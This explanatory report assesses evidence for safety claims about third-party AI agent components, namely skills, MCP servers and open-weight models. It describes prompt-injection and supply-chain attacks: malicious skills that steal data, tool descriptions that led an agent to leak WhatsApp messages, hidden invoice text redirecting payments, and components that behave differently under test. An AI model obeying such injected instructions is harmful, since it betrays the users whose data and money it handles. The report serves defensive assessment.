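# Grading the Evidence for Safety Claims about Third-Party AI Components

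## Components, claims and the evidence offered for them

Organisations that run AI agents usually build them partly from other people's work. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can read files, run programs and send requests as well as write text. A company may take the model from one publisher, the instructions for a task from another, and the link to its accounting software from a third. In this report, the supplier is whoever publishes or sells such a component, and the buyer is whoever decides whether to use it, even if it is free. Suppliers describe their components as safe or secure and offer evidence ranging from a sentence on a web page to an auditor's report. The buyer has to judge how well that evidence supports the claim, knowing that the supplier may have worked hard to make it look good.

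### What a component can reach

A skill is a folder of written instructions that an agent loads to gain an ability. The Agent Skills *Specification*, an open format for these folders, requires one file containing a name, a description and instructions in ordinary prose. The author may add scripts for the agent to run. The agent reads the names and descriptions of all its skills when it starts, a skill's full instructions when a task seems to call for them, and other files only as needed. A skill can therefore do harm through its code or through its prose, which steers a model that already has its own permissions. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, written by the engineers who introduced the format, warns that a malicious skill can direct the agent to send data out.

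The extent of the damage depends on the agent. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that skills for one popular agent, OpenClaw, run code with the agent's full system permissions. A single bad skill can therefore reach passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Security researchers found 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, within weeks of its launch. One account had published 677 of them.

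An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common message format that Anthropic released in November 2024. Some servers run locally, on the buyer's machine. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that a local server has the same privileges as the client, the application that connects to it, so without a sandbox a hostile server can run any command that the client could. A remote server runs on the supplier's machines and lacks this direct access to the buyer's files, but it receives whatever the agent sends and any credentials the buyer grants. The descriptions of its tools also go into the model's input.

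Tool descriptions can pose more risk than they appear to. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, recounts a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server to an agent that also used a trusted server for WhatsApp. The wording of the malicious server's tool descriptions led the client to expose the user's WhatsApp messages without notifying the user or getting their approval.

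A model is a set of numerical weights with the code needed to run them. The supplier of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and the buyer can run them on its own machines. Some file formats can carry code that executes when the file is loaded. Apart from that, a model only produces text, and the surrounding system turns some of that text into actions, so the model can act only on what the buyer has connected to it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that refuses harmful requests in a plain chat may still enable harm once a developer combines it with tools over a long task.

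A company might want an agent to process invoices from its vendors. The agent would open each invoice, compare it with the purchase order and enter a payment for a clerk to release. A public marketplace offers a skill that includes instructions for the job and a script to extract totals and bank details from PDF files. Its listing has a badge showing that it passed a scan. A start-up runs a remote MCP server that links agents to accounting software. The start-up has a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion of a service company's controls over matters such as security. The model is open-weight, and its publisher has posted a table of safety test results. The script might send bank details to a stranger, the server might show one customer's ledger to another, and the model might follow an instruction, written in white text in an invoice, to pay a different account.

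### Turning "it is secure" into a claim

All three suppliers will say that their component is secure. Nobody can test that as it stands, because no particular observation would show it to be false. A testable claim needs four things: the component and its version, the property it should have, the conditions of use, and the adversary against whom the property should hold. For the invoice agent the company might write:

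> *Skill:* Version 1.4 of the invoice skill, with the folder hash on file, sends no invoice data to any outside address when the agent runs it on PDF invoices with ordinary network access, even if its publisher wrote it to steal data.

> When the agent connects over protocol version 2026-07-28, release 3.2 of the start-up's hosted MCP server returns the company's ledger records only to requests that carry the company's credentials. This claim assumes that the attacker is another customer of the start-up.

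> The model enters a bank account other than the vendor's registered one for fewer than 1 in 1,000 invoices that contain hidden instructions. This claim applies to the model whose weights match the hash on file, running under the company's standing instructions with only the payment-entry tool connected. It assumes that the attacker can write anything in the invoice but cannot see the company's instructions.

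The hash in two of these is a short fingerprint computed from the files, and it changes if a single character is altered. It matters for skills because the Agent Skills format doesn't require a version number, and two different folders can carry the same one if their authors add it as metadata. The buyer of the hosted server has no files to fingerprint and depends on the start-up to report its releases truthfully, a weakness in the claim that more careful wording can't remove.

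The protocol version also matters. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project replaced the protocol's stateful core with one in which each request stands alone. A server that has to remember something between requests now issues a handle, such as a workflow number, and receives it back with the next request. According to the Model Context Protocol guidance, an attacker who guesses a handle can reach another user's data if the server does not check whom the handle belongs to. Tests of session handling under an earlier version would not have covered this risk.

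Being vague about which property was measured does as much harm. An audit by the security company Snyk found at least one security flaw in 36.8% of the skills on ClawHub. Jiang and colleagues report this figure correctly but later in the same survey call it a "malicious-skill rate". A carelessly written script and one written to steal both count as flawed, but a buyer would want to treat them very differently.

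Conditions of use matter most for the model. An old test result no longer describes the system in use if somebody enables a new tool, rewrites the standing instructions or relaxes a filter, even though the weights stay the same. Brundage and colleagues call this problem configuration drift. If the company later lets the agent release payments without the clerk, it needs a new claim.

The adversary differs in each of the three claims. In the skill claim it is the supplier, in the server claim another customer, and in the model claim a stranger who sends an invoice. The server claim does not cover the start-up's own staff reading the ledger. A company worried about this would need a second claim, because evidence for the first will not bear on it.

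*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a similar approach for large models. Reviewers check a specific safety claim, its evidence and assumptions, and the conditions under which it holds for weak inferences between them.

All this work concerns assurance, which is the confidence that evidence justifies about whether a component is safe in use. Assurance is distinct from safety itself. A harmless script may have no evidence behind it except its author's word, and Brundage and colleagues note that an audit could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. More assurance does not by itself make a component safer, though an assessor may find a fault that the supplier then repairs.

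### Who examines what

An assessor is whoever produces the evidence. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard vocabulary of the testing and certification trade, classifies assessments by the assessor's relation to the thing being assessed. A first-party assessment is one done by the organisation that provides the thing, a second-party assessment by somebody with a user's interest in it, such as a purchaser, and a third-party assessment by somebody who is independent of the provider and has no user interest. If a supplier hires an outside consultant and controls the work, the assessment is still first-party. The term "third-party component" means only that somebody other than the buyer made the component.

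In the invoice case, the publisher's table of test results is first-party evidence, and the company's own tests are second-party evidence. The accounting firm behind the SOC 2 report is a third party. NIST, the US standards institute, notes in a presentation that a third party has no interest in the sale but does have a financial interest in the assessment. The marketplace is harder to classify. ISO/IEC list "advertisers or promoters" of an object among first-party assessors, and a marketplace that features a skill on its front page is promoting it. The marketplace also has a reputation with buyers to protect, so the first-party label is arguable, but its badge is probably not third-party evidence in the full sense.

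What the assessor examines is a separate matter from who the assessor is. The usual kinds of evidence form four tiers.

| Tier | What the assessor examines | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | The supplier's own knowledge of its component; the buyer sees only the resulting statement | The publisher's table of safety results for the model |
| Static analysis | Code, instructions and model files, without running them | The marketplace's scan of the skill |
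| Sandbox and behavioural testing | What the component does when it runs in isolation, or how a model responds to chosen inputs | A trial with fake invoices that contain hidden instructions |
| Independent audit | Records, staff, processes and sometimes the component, with access that outsiders lack | The start-up's SOC 2 report |

The order reflects the time and access each kind of evidence requires, and does not guarantee strength. A supplier can write a statement in an afternoon, while an audit may take months and require internal records. But an engineer who reads all forty lines of a skill's script will learn more about where the bank details go than an auditor who spends months on the publisher's hiring and backup procedures. Even an expensive assessment can produce weak evidence. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) attributes the quality of the evidence to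 the assessor's impartiality, consistency and competence, and to whether the standard used suits the purpose.

Older schemes combine the tiers differently. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard, an approved laboratory evaluates an IT product's security against a written target, at one of seven levels of depth. In app store review, the store's operator checks an app against the store's rules before listing it.

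### Gaming, and what a pass is worth

Gaming means making the evidence look good without making the claim true. A supplier has five routes to it.

The most obvious problem is a *false statement*. An MCP server's supplier can mark a tool as read-only when it deletes records, so the Model Context Protocol (2026) project requires clients to treat such marks as untrusted unless they trust the server. Numbers can also be false. Somebody faked 4,000 downloads to raise the ranking of ClawHub's most-downloaded skill, which had nine vulnerabilities, two of them critical.

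Evidence with a *narrow scope* may be entirely true and still not show that the whole product is safe. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot standard that covers the electrical safety of the cord but not the heating element. The start-up could do the same by commissioning a report on its billing website and showing it to customers of its MCP server.

A supplier can also *choose a lenient assessor* by trying several and presenting the one that passed it. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement for auditors partly to prevent this.

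*Different behaviour under test* requires a component that detects a test or waits for it to end. The NSA reports that the malicious server in the WhatsApp demonstration presented a harmless instruction at installation and switched to a harmful one after its second use, so a tester who stopped after two uses would have passed it.

The remaining route is *change after approval*, where the supplier submits a clean version and replaces it later. The NSA warns that an MCP server users have already approved can often gain new capabilities or new access to data without further approval. Changes made by honest suppliers can invalidate a claim just as thoroughly.

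An assessor who is good at finding mistakes may be poor at finding fraud. Brundage and colleagues write that audits at the two lower grades of their scheme for auditing AI developers can detect unintentional errors but are less likely to detect fraud.

The *likelihood ratio of a pass* puts a number on the difference. It is the share of true claims that pass an assessment, divided by the share of false claims that pass it:

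likelihood ratio of a pass = P(pass | claim true) ÷ P(pass | claim false)

Suppose 95% of true claims and 10% of false ones pass a test. A pass then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the ratio of those rates, 0.95 ÷ 0.10, or 9.5. Now suppose that suppliers with false claims obtain the test, practice on it, and pass 90% of the time. The ratio falls to 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, which is close to the value of 1 at which a pass would not change the odds at all.

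Suppose the publishers of 1,000 skills all claim that their skills send no data out, and the claim is false for 100 of them. Before any publisher rehearses for the test, 855 skills with true claims and 10 with false claims pass, so a buyer who admits only passing skills cuts the share with false claims from 10% to about 1.2%. After rehearsal, the same 855 pass, but so do 90 with false claims, which make up 9.5% of the skills admitted. The test costs as much to run as before and still rejects 45 skills whose claims are true.

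After rehearsal, a failed test is still stronger evidence than a passed one. False claims fail 18 times as often as true ones before rehearsal (90% against 5%) and twice as often afterwards (10% against 5%). A buyer can therefore reasonably keep rejecting claims that fail a test, even when a pass is no longer a reason to accept them.

Like rehearsal, selective reporting lowers the ratio. Suppose five assessors each pass 10% of false claims, and their errors are independent. A supplier who goes to all five and shows only the best result will have a pass to show for about 41% of false claims. Nearly every true claim will also pass at least once, so the ratio drops from 9.5 to about 2.4, even though each assessor is as careful as before. The buyer would have to know about the other four attempts to read the result correctly.

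An adaptive supplier is one who knows the test and changes the component until it passes. A tier of evidence resists gaming to the extent that its ratio stays high against such a supplier, and this resistance may vary from one claim to another. Buyers will usually have to estimate the ratio. A scanner's record against last year's malicious skills is a poor guide to how well it will work this year if publishers can run the same scanner before they upload.

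## Reading what the supplier says about its own component

A supplier's own statement is usually the first evidence a buyer receives, and for many components the only evidence. The supplier often knows more about the component than an outside assessor will. But the buyer sees only the statement, and the supplier could write the same one even if it were hiding a problem.

### Questionnaires, cards and labels

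The buyer chooses the questions in a security questionnaire. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes a standard set of more than 250, which a cloud supplier answers with yes, no or not applicable. Standard questions save time, but they rarely address the claim the buyer cares about. The start-up in the invoice example could truthfully answer that it encrypts stored customer data. But its server decrypts a ledger before sending it, so the answer doesn't show whether the server checks who requested the ledger.

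A supplier chooses which questions to answer in its model card, a short document on a model's training, intended uses and test results. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed the format. A system card is usually longer and also covers the safeguards around the model. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a large host of open models. The cards covered training most consistently and often left out evaluation and limitations. The publisher of the invoice company's model did post test results, but results on how often the model refuses to help build a weapon would not show what it does with hidden text in an invoice.

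App privacy labels are the form that outsiders can most easily check. Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to declare what data their apps collect, and it shows their answers in its App Store. For *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest* (2022), Simon Koch and colleagues opened 1,687 apps from the German store and searched their traffic for 18 known data values and for advertising and tracking domains. At least 276 apps, or 16%, sent data that their labels did not declare. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers only opened the apps and did not log in or use them.

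*Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig et al., 2022) studied 1,759 apps from Apple's UK App Store. About 69% of the apps whose privacy labels declared no data collection contacted a known tracking domain when first opened, compared with about 92% of those that declared some. The labels therefore carried some information, but a buyer who took "no data collection" to mean "no trackers" would usually have been wrong. An app that contacts a tracker may still have an accurate label, because Apple's definition of collection excludes data that the recipient discards after serving the request. A false label may also be an honest mistake, since many developers include advertising code written by others and may not know what it sends.

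### Hints from an MCP server

An MCP server describes its own tools to the client and can attach four optional hints, called annotations. They indicate whether a tool only reads data, whether its changes may be destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether the tool reaches outside systems. A client might use the read-only hint to decide whether to ask the user before calling the tool. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), states that "clients MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers."

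The rule is nearly circular, since a buyer who already trusts the server has less need of the hint. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag that it could not trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. Model Context Protocol recounts that the project settled on calling all annotations hints and letting each client decide how much weight to give them. Most clients treat any installed server as trusted. The invoice company may therefore have made its agent trust the start-up's hints by installing the start-up's server.

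The defaults make the hints even weaker evidence. If a server sends no hints, the client should assume that the tool makes changes, that they may be destructive, that repeating a call is unsafe and that the tool reaches outside systems. Every hint that departs from these defaults makes the client treat the tool as safer, so a dishonest supplier has a reason to send the same hints as an honest supplier of a harmless tool. When a buyer needs a guarantee, such as that a tool cannot send data out, the project recommends network controls or a sandbox instead.

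The specification also lets a server offer different tools to different credentials. The company could read the hints for every tool available to its trial account and still miss a tool that appears only for its production account.

### What a signature adds

A supplier signs a package by computing a hash of its files and using a secret key to produce a signature from that hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key signed these files and that nobody has changed them since. If the buyer knows whose key it is, they also know who published the package.

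The supplier's description of the package may still be false. In 2020 customers of SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, installed updates that contained a back door. Intruders had planted it in the company's build system, and the company then signed the updates as usual. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) argues that an agent should treat even a signed skill as untrusted code until somebody has verified its behaviour, and proposes that every skill carry a verification level separate from its signature.

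A skill starts as "unverified", and a person must approve every action that the agent could not undo. It becomes "declared" when a signer the buyer trusts has examined its contents and attests that its effects stay within a stated list. The agent then stops asking for approval of irreversible actions on that list. Metere's two higher levels require an adversarial test and a machine-checked proof, and he calls the second aspirational. A stranger's signature would not exempt the invoice skill from approval, so the clerk would still have to release each payment. Metere warns, however, that people who face too many approval requests start to approve them without proper scrutiny.

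An old package's signature also stays valid, so an attacker can offer a buyer an old version with a flaw that has since been fixed. Metere's scheme rejects any version older than one it has already seen. If the component runs on a remote server, the buyer gets no files on which to check a signature.

Signatures also make a statement hard to disown. If the supplier signs its claim along with its files, a buyer who later finds the claim false can show who made it, though this matters only if being exposed would harm the supplier.

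### When a false statement pays

Suppose a supplier knows that its statement is false. Let G be what it gains if buyers believe the statement, p the chance that somebody catches it, and F the penalty. The false statement pays, on average, when

G > p × F

A supplier that gains $50,000 by lying and faces a $1 million penalty if caught will profit on average when the chance of being caught is below 5%. At 2%, the expected penalty is $20,000, so the supplier gains $30,000 on average. At 10%, the expected penalty is $100,000, so it loses $50,000 on average.

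The relevant penalty is what the supplier would actually lose. A start-up with $200,000 in the bank cannot pay $1 million, so for the same gain its threshold rises from 5% to 25%. An anonymous publisher of a free skill might lose only an account and open another the same day, so almost any gain is enough to make a false statement worthwhile. A supplier can also make the same false statement to ten buyers, which multiplies the gain but gives more people a chance to notice.

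A penalty for false statements makes a supplier's signed statement better evidence because it deters some suppliers with false claims from signing. If suppliers with false claims sign as readily as those with true ones, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the signature provides no evidence. If all suppliers with true claims sign but the penalty deters 60% of those with false ones, the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5. This is modest evidence, but the buyer gets it without examining anything.

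The condition does not cover suppliers who believe what they say. A penalty may still push them to check first.

### Advertised capabilities as a market for lemons

The economist George Akerlof argued in 1970 that when buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad ones, or "lemons", they pay only an average price, so owners of good cars withdraw and the average quality of the cars for sale falls. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies this argument to AI agents that advertise their abilities to one another through MCP and similar protocols.

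His model has reliable and unreliable providers. Callers see what a provider advertises but not how reliable it is, and providers earn more when callers think they are reliable. Advertising is free and nobody verifies it, so an unreliable provider can copy a reliable one's advertisement word for word. Callers can do no better than give every provider the same average level of trust. Reliability costs money and brings no extra income, so no provider pays for it, and all of them end up unreliable.

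Mittal then adds a test. A reliable provider can pass it at a cost of c_H, while an unreliable one must pay c_H + c, because faking the ability takes extra work. Let g be the extra income from being thought reliable. The test can separate the two kinds of provider exactly when

c_H ≤ g and c > g − c_H

The first condition makes the test worth taking for a provider who can honestly pass. The second makes the full cost of faking it, c_H + c, larger than the gain, g. If the test costs an honest provider nothing, the requirement is c > g.

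The risk of losing future business can partly replace a penalty for overclaiming. Mittal estimates that a provider who overclaims stands to lose roughly p × g × δ ÷ (1 − δ), where p is the chance of detection in each period and δ is the weight the provider gives to the next period's income relative to this one's. For that loss alone to exceed the gain g, p must be greater than (1 − δ) ÷ δ. A patient provider with δ = 0.9 is deterred once the chance of detection passes about 11%. At δ = 0.5, even certain detection only makes the loss equal to the gain, and a publisher who plans to disappear next week has an even lower δ.

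The argument for repair depends on repeated dealings between the parties, lasting identities, and callers who can check at least some tasks. Skill marketplaces with disposable accounts lack lasting identities. The argument for collapse depends on exaggeration having no consequences for the supplier, which is too pessimistic for a supplier with a contract and a reputation, though close to the truth for an anonymous one. Mittal reports no measurements of a live system. He ran a simulation with the two reliabilities set at 0.55 and 0.92. The simulated market fell to 0.55 without a test and stayed near 0.92 when faking cost one and a half times the gain. These results illustrate the algebra but are not evidence about ClawHub or any other marketplace.

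### Defence contractors' scores

US defence contracting has relied on self-attestation backed by real penalties. Contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information must meet 110 security requirements in a NIST standard, SP 800-171. They score themselves on a scale from −203 to 110 and post the result in a government database.

MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, posted a score of 104 in January 2021. According to the US Justice Department, an outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its score was actually −142. The company did not update the figure until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money. The whistleblower who brought the case received $851,000 of that. Such rewards make false statements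 more likely to be caught, because the supplier's own staff are often best placed to know that a statement is false.

One prosecuted case does not show how often scores are wrong, or by how much, but two reports suggest a wider problem. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that contractors doubted their own scores even as those scores reached a record high. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes similar findings from surveys by Kiteworks and CyberSheath. Both companies sell compliance products or services to contractors, so they gain if contractors feel unprepared. Doubts reported in a survey are also weaker evidence than a second assessment of the same systems.

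The Pentagon had planned many more outside assessments. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) began with a phase of self-assessment, and from 10 November 2026 a second phase would have made certification by outside assessors a condition of some contracts. On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase and kept the first. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports that it did so because government research suggested the rules would drive many firms out of defence work. *CMMC Phase II Suspended*, a guide for contractors from the technology supplier August Schell, explains that new contracts may require only self-assessed levels while the programme is under review.

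SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department had received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments by September, and that over half supported the pause. Meanwhile, the department was relying on self-assessments and its own evaluations. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's long-standing problems.

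Civilian software rules have loosened too. In 2022 the White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies to obtain signed statements from software producers confirming that they followed secure development practices. It rescinded that requirement in January 2026 with memorandum M-26-05. Agencies may still ask for the signed statement, but each now decides what assurance it needs.

### The case for asking

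Self-attestation has remained in use through these reversals partly because it is cheap. An outside assessment of a small contractor can cost more than the contract is worth, while a statement takes a few hours to write. A written statement also puts the claim on record, so a later test or incident can show it was wrong.

It also creates liability. *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*, a note from the law firm Jenner & Block, points out that contractors with inaccurate scores still face suits under the False Claims Act. The firm thinks the risk may even have grown, because self-assessment is for now the main check. A private buyer cannot use that statute to recover its own losses, so it has to write the penalty into its contract.

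A supplier gains little by inventing weaknesses in its own component, so what it says about weaknesses is more credible than what it says about strengths. The limitations section is therefore often the most credible part of a model card. A refusal to put a claim in writing is informative for the same reason, though some honest suppliers refuse on their lawyers' advice.

### What to ask for in the invoice example

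The company should first find out who would face consequences if a statement were false. The publisher of the invoice skill may be only an account name. In that case, the company should ask for a signed copy of version 1.4, with a list of every outside address the script contacts and every command it runs. It should check the list, because the publisher risks nothing by getting it wrong. Even the answer "no outside addresses" is useful, because a single outside connection would disprove it.

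The start-up has a legal name and a contract to lose. The company could ask it to sign something close to the claim itself:

> Release 3.2 of the hosted server returns the customer's ledger records only to requests that carry the customer's credentials. On every request, the server checks that any workflow handle belongs to the account presenting it. The supplier will give 14 days' notice before it changes this check or adds a tool, and will report any breach of this warranty within 72 hours of discovering it.

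The liability clause needs as much attention as the warranty. Contracts for hosted software often cap the supplier's liability at a year's fees. If that comes to $12,000 and the false statement is worth $50,000 to the start-up, the start-up profits from lying even when the company is certain to find out. Many courts will not apply a cap to deliberate fraud, but the company would have to prove intent. A higher cap for this one warranty would be worth paying for. The company should also save the list of tools and hints that its production account receives, and set its agent to ask the clerk before using any tool that can write to the ledger, regardless of the hints.

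The model's publisher probably disclaims all warranties, as open-weight licences usually do, so the company should ask for evidence that it can rerun. Mittal similarly argues that a claim about advertised capabilities becomes credible when it identifies the evaluation, its date, the number of samples and the version tested, because an overclaimer cannot easily imitate results that others can reproduce. For the table of safety results, the company needs the hash of the tested weights, the standing instructions and tools in place during the test, the number of documents with hidden instructions, the number of failures, and the test files. If the publisher measured only refusals in a plain chat, its results don't cover payments to the wrong account, and the company will have to test for those itself.

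## Inspecting code, instructions and model files without running them

Static analysis can check some of a supplier's claims, such as the invoice publisher's list of the outside addresses its script contacts, but only if the company has the files. The start-up's MCP server runs remotely, so the company can scan the tool descriptions it sends but not the code that controls who may see the ledger.

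### How a scanner reads a skill

Cisco's *Architecture* describes the order in which the company's open-source Skill Scanner works. The scanner first lists every file in the folder, unpacks archives and checks whether each file matches the type its name suggests. In the invoice skill, it should find one instruction file and one Python script. A program with a name ending in .pdf would stand out at this stage.

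The scanner then applies pattern rules, each describing text or bytes that often occur in harmful files, such as a command that downloads a program and immediately runs it. The scanner in NVIDIA's *Scanning Agent Skills* covers 68 such patterns. Rules are fast and give the same result every time, but they match a line regardless of its purpose. A script that reads an access key to log in to the buyer's own accounting software can match the same rule as a script that steals the key.

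Data-flow analysis traces values through a program to find paths from the places where sensitive data enter to the places where data can leave. In the invoice script, bank details enter when the script reads a PDF. If it stores them in a variable and later passes that variable to a function that sends a web request, the analysis reports the path. A script that contacts the same address only to check for updates has a network call but no such path.

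A language model then reads the instructions and scripts together and judges whether the skill's actions fit its stated purpose. Cisco's scanner gives the model the file inventory and the most serious findings from the earlier steps. Another language model pass can remove likely false alarms.

Several of these steps are optional. The scanner traces data through shell commands by default, but it traces data through Python only if the user turns that on, and it uses a language model only if the user supplies access to one. A marketplace's "scanned" badge could therefore represent very different amounts of work, so the company should ask which steps the marketplace ran. Even a full scan has limits, and Cisco's *Skill Scanner* states that a scan with no findings "does not guarantee that a skill is secure".

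### Why instructions are harder to judge than code

A line of code does much the same thing whoever runs it, but the effect of a written instruction depends on the model that reads it and the other text in that model's context. Whether the instruction is acceptable depends on the skill's task. *SkillLite* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) points out that network access and running commands are normal for a skill that deploys software but not for one that processes documents. An instruction to send a copy of every invoice to "the archive" could be good bookkeeping or theft, and the skill's folder may not show who owns the archive.

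One remedy is to compare the documentation with the code. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines D(s) as the set of capabilities declared in the documentation of skill s, and C(s) as the set implemented in its code. Each capability pairs a resource with a kind of access to it. For the invoice skill, D(s) might contain only "PDF files, read". If C(s) also contains "network, send", the skill has an undocumented capability. But a publisher can remove this mismatch by declaring the network access and giving an innocent reason for it.

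The comparison also requires code, but 88.5% of the 31,132 skills that Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied in *Agent Skills in the Wild* contained only instructions.

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones, and found that harmful instructions were harder to detect than harmful code. AI-Infra-Guard, a Tencent scanner that relies on a language model, caught 99.2% of the malicious skills whose harm lay in code but 74.8% of those whose harm lay in instructions. For Cisco's scanner without a language model, the rates were 46.9% and 18.7%. AI-Infra-Guard caught only 35.8% of the skills whose instructions told the agent to put biased or false content in its answers. Harmless skills also give an agent a role and tell it how to answer, so such instructions are weak evidence that a skill is malicious.

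The gap can be avoided. With its language model turned on, a scanner from the software company Sentry still caught 97.6% of the attacks in instructions, but it also flagged 23% of the harmless skills.

### Two surveys of published skills

Liu and colleagues collected their skills from two marketplaces in December 2025. Their pipeline used pattern rules and ready-made text classifiers to pick out candidates, then used a language model to decide whether each candidate was vulnerable. It found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of the skills.

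To check the pipeline, two researchers labelled 200 skills by hand and found 63 vulnerable. The pipeline caught 52 of the 63 (a recall of 82.5%) and wrongly flagged 8 of the other 137, so 86.7% of the skills it flagged were vulnerable (its precision). A pass therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 5.4, meaning that a skill without vulnerabilities was about 5.4 times as likely to pass as a vulnerable one. Pattern rules alone had higher recall (91.2%) but lower precision (71.4%), so the language model removed false alarms but also some correct flags.

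Liu and colleagues use "vulnerability" broadly, to cover deliberate malice, careless code and patterns that could be dangerous even if nobody meant harm. For example, they count a skill as vulnerable if it doesn't specify which versions of software it installs. They say their method cannot reliably tell these categories apart, but report that 5.2% of skills contain patterns that strongly suggest malice. Four of the eight false alarms were legitimate security tools, which need access to sensitive files.

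The verdicts were also somewhat unstable. When the researchers ran the language model three times on the same candidates, 94.5% of the verdicts were identical. When they reworded its prompt, agreement was 91.0%. They therefore put the true share of vulnerable skills between 23% and 30%. A publisher whose skill narrowly fails such a scan might get it through by submitting it again. The two researchers who reviewed 200 skills themselves also disagreed at first about 34 of them.

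A larger survey suggests that the share of skills that fail a scan depends heavily on the scanner. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 distinct skills from three marketplaces and GitHub. They compared the marketplaces' own scan results with those of Cisco's scanner and of an analysis they built on the language model GPT-5.3. The share of skills that failed ranged from 3.8%, for one of the scanners on the marketplace Skills.sh, to 41.9%, for OpenClaw's scanner on ClawHub. Cisco's scanner failed similar shares on ClawHub (16.7%) and Skills.sh (14.0%), which suggests that the scanners differ more than the skills do, though some of the spread could come from real differences between marketplaces.

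Five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills on Skills.sh. At least one of them flagged 8,402 skills, or 31%, but only 33 were flagged by all five.

| Number of scanners that flagged the skill | Skills |
|---|---|
| Exactly one | 6,032 |
| Two | 1,629 |
| Three | 540 |
| Four | 168 |
| All five | 33 |

A buyer who rejects every skill that at least one scanner flags would exclude almost a third of this marketplace, while one who rejects only the skills that every scanner flags would exclude about one in 800. The low agreement doesn't show which scanners are wrong, because two scanners that look for different faults can both be right and still rarely flag the same skill.

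Holzbauer and colleagues then checked whether flagged skills still looked suspicious in the context of the software projects they came from. For example, a skill that handles passwords is less alarming in a project that makes a password manager. They randomly sampled 3,000 of the 8,153 skill-project pairs for which both Cisco's scanner and their own analysis had raised a serious alarm, and managed to copy the projects for 2,887. A language model compared each skill with the project's description and up to three of the project's code files. Only 15 of the 2,887 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

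Holzbauer and colleagues state that their method establishes no ground truth, so 0.52% cannot be read as the share of flagged skills that are malicious. They also state that a capable attacker could build a project whose documentation and code look harmless. This is possible because the supplier writes both the skill and the surrounding project. The sample also left out ClawHub, where security researchers had found the 1,184 malicious skills, because skills there have no GitHub project to compare them with.

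As a check, two reviewers inspected 18 of the flagged projects by hand and judged all of them benign. The researchers acknowledge that this sample is small. Even with no malicious projects among the 18, the true share could still be as high as 15% at the usual 95% confidence level. The study gives good reason to think that most flags on Skills.sh are false alarms, but it provides much less evidence about how many malicious skills the scanners or the context check missed.

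### What a flag and a pass are worth

*MalSkillBench* allows a direct comparison because it uses skills already known to be malicious or harmless. The likelihood ratios below are calculated from its counts. A flag's likelihood ratio is the rate at which a scanner flags malicious skills divided by the rate at which it flags harmless ones.

| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged | Ratio of a pass | Ratio of a flag |
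|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with language model | 98.4% | 23.4% | 47 | 4.2 |
| Cisco, with language model | 92.7% | 36.6% | 8.7 | 2.5 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| Cisco, rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% | 1.4 | 14 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 1.3 | about 200 |

VirusTotal, a service that checks files against many antivirus engines, flagged only four of the 4,000 harmless skills. A flag from VirusTotal is nearly conclusive evidence that a skill is harmful, but a pass is almost no evidence that it is safe. A pass from Sentry's scanner is strong evidence of safety, while a flag mostly means that someone should review the skill. A buyer who sees a badge needs to know which kind of scanner it is based on.

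The researchers did not adjust the malicious skills to get past the scanners, so these ratios describe only suppliers who have not done so either. A language model wrote more than four fifths of the malicious skills, and the researchers kept only those that did harm in a sandbox. The ratios also depend on the test set. VirusTotal's catch rate on the full benchmark differed by 66 percentage points from its rate on the 703 malicious skills that the team had found in public registries. Of those 703 skills, 81% came from two accounts.

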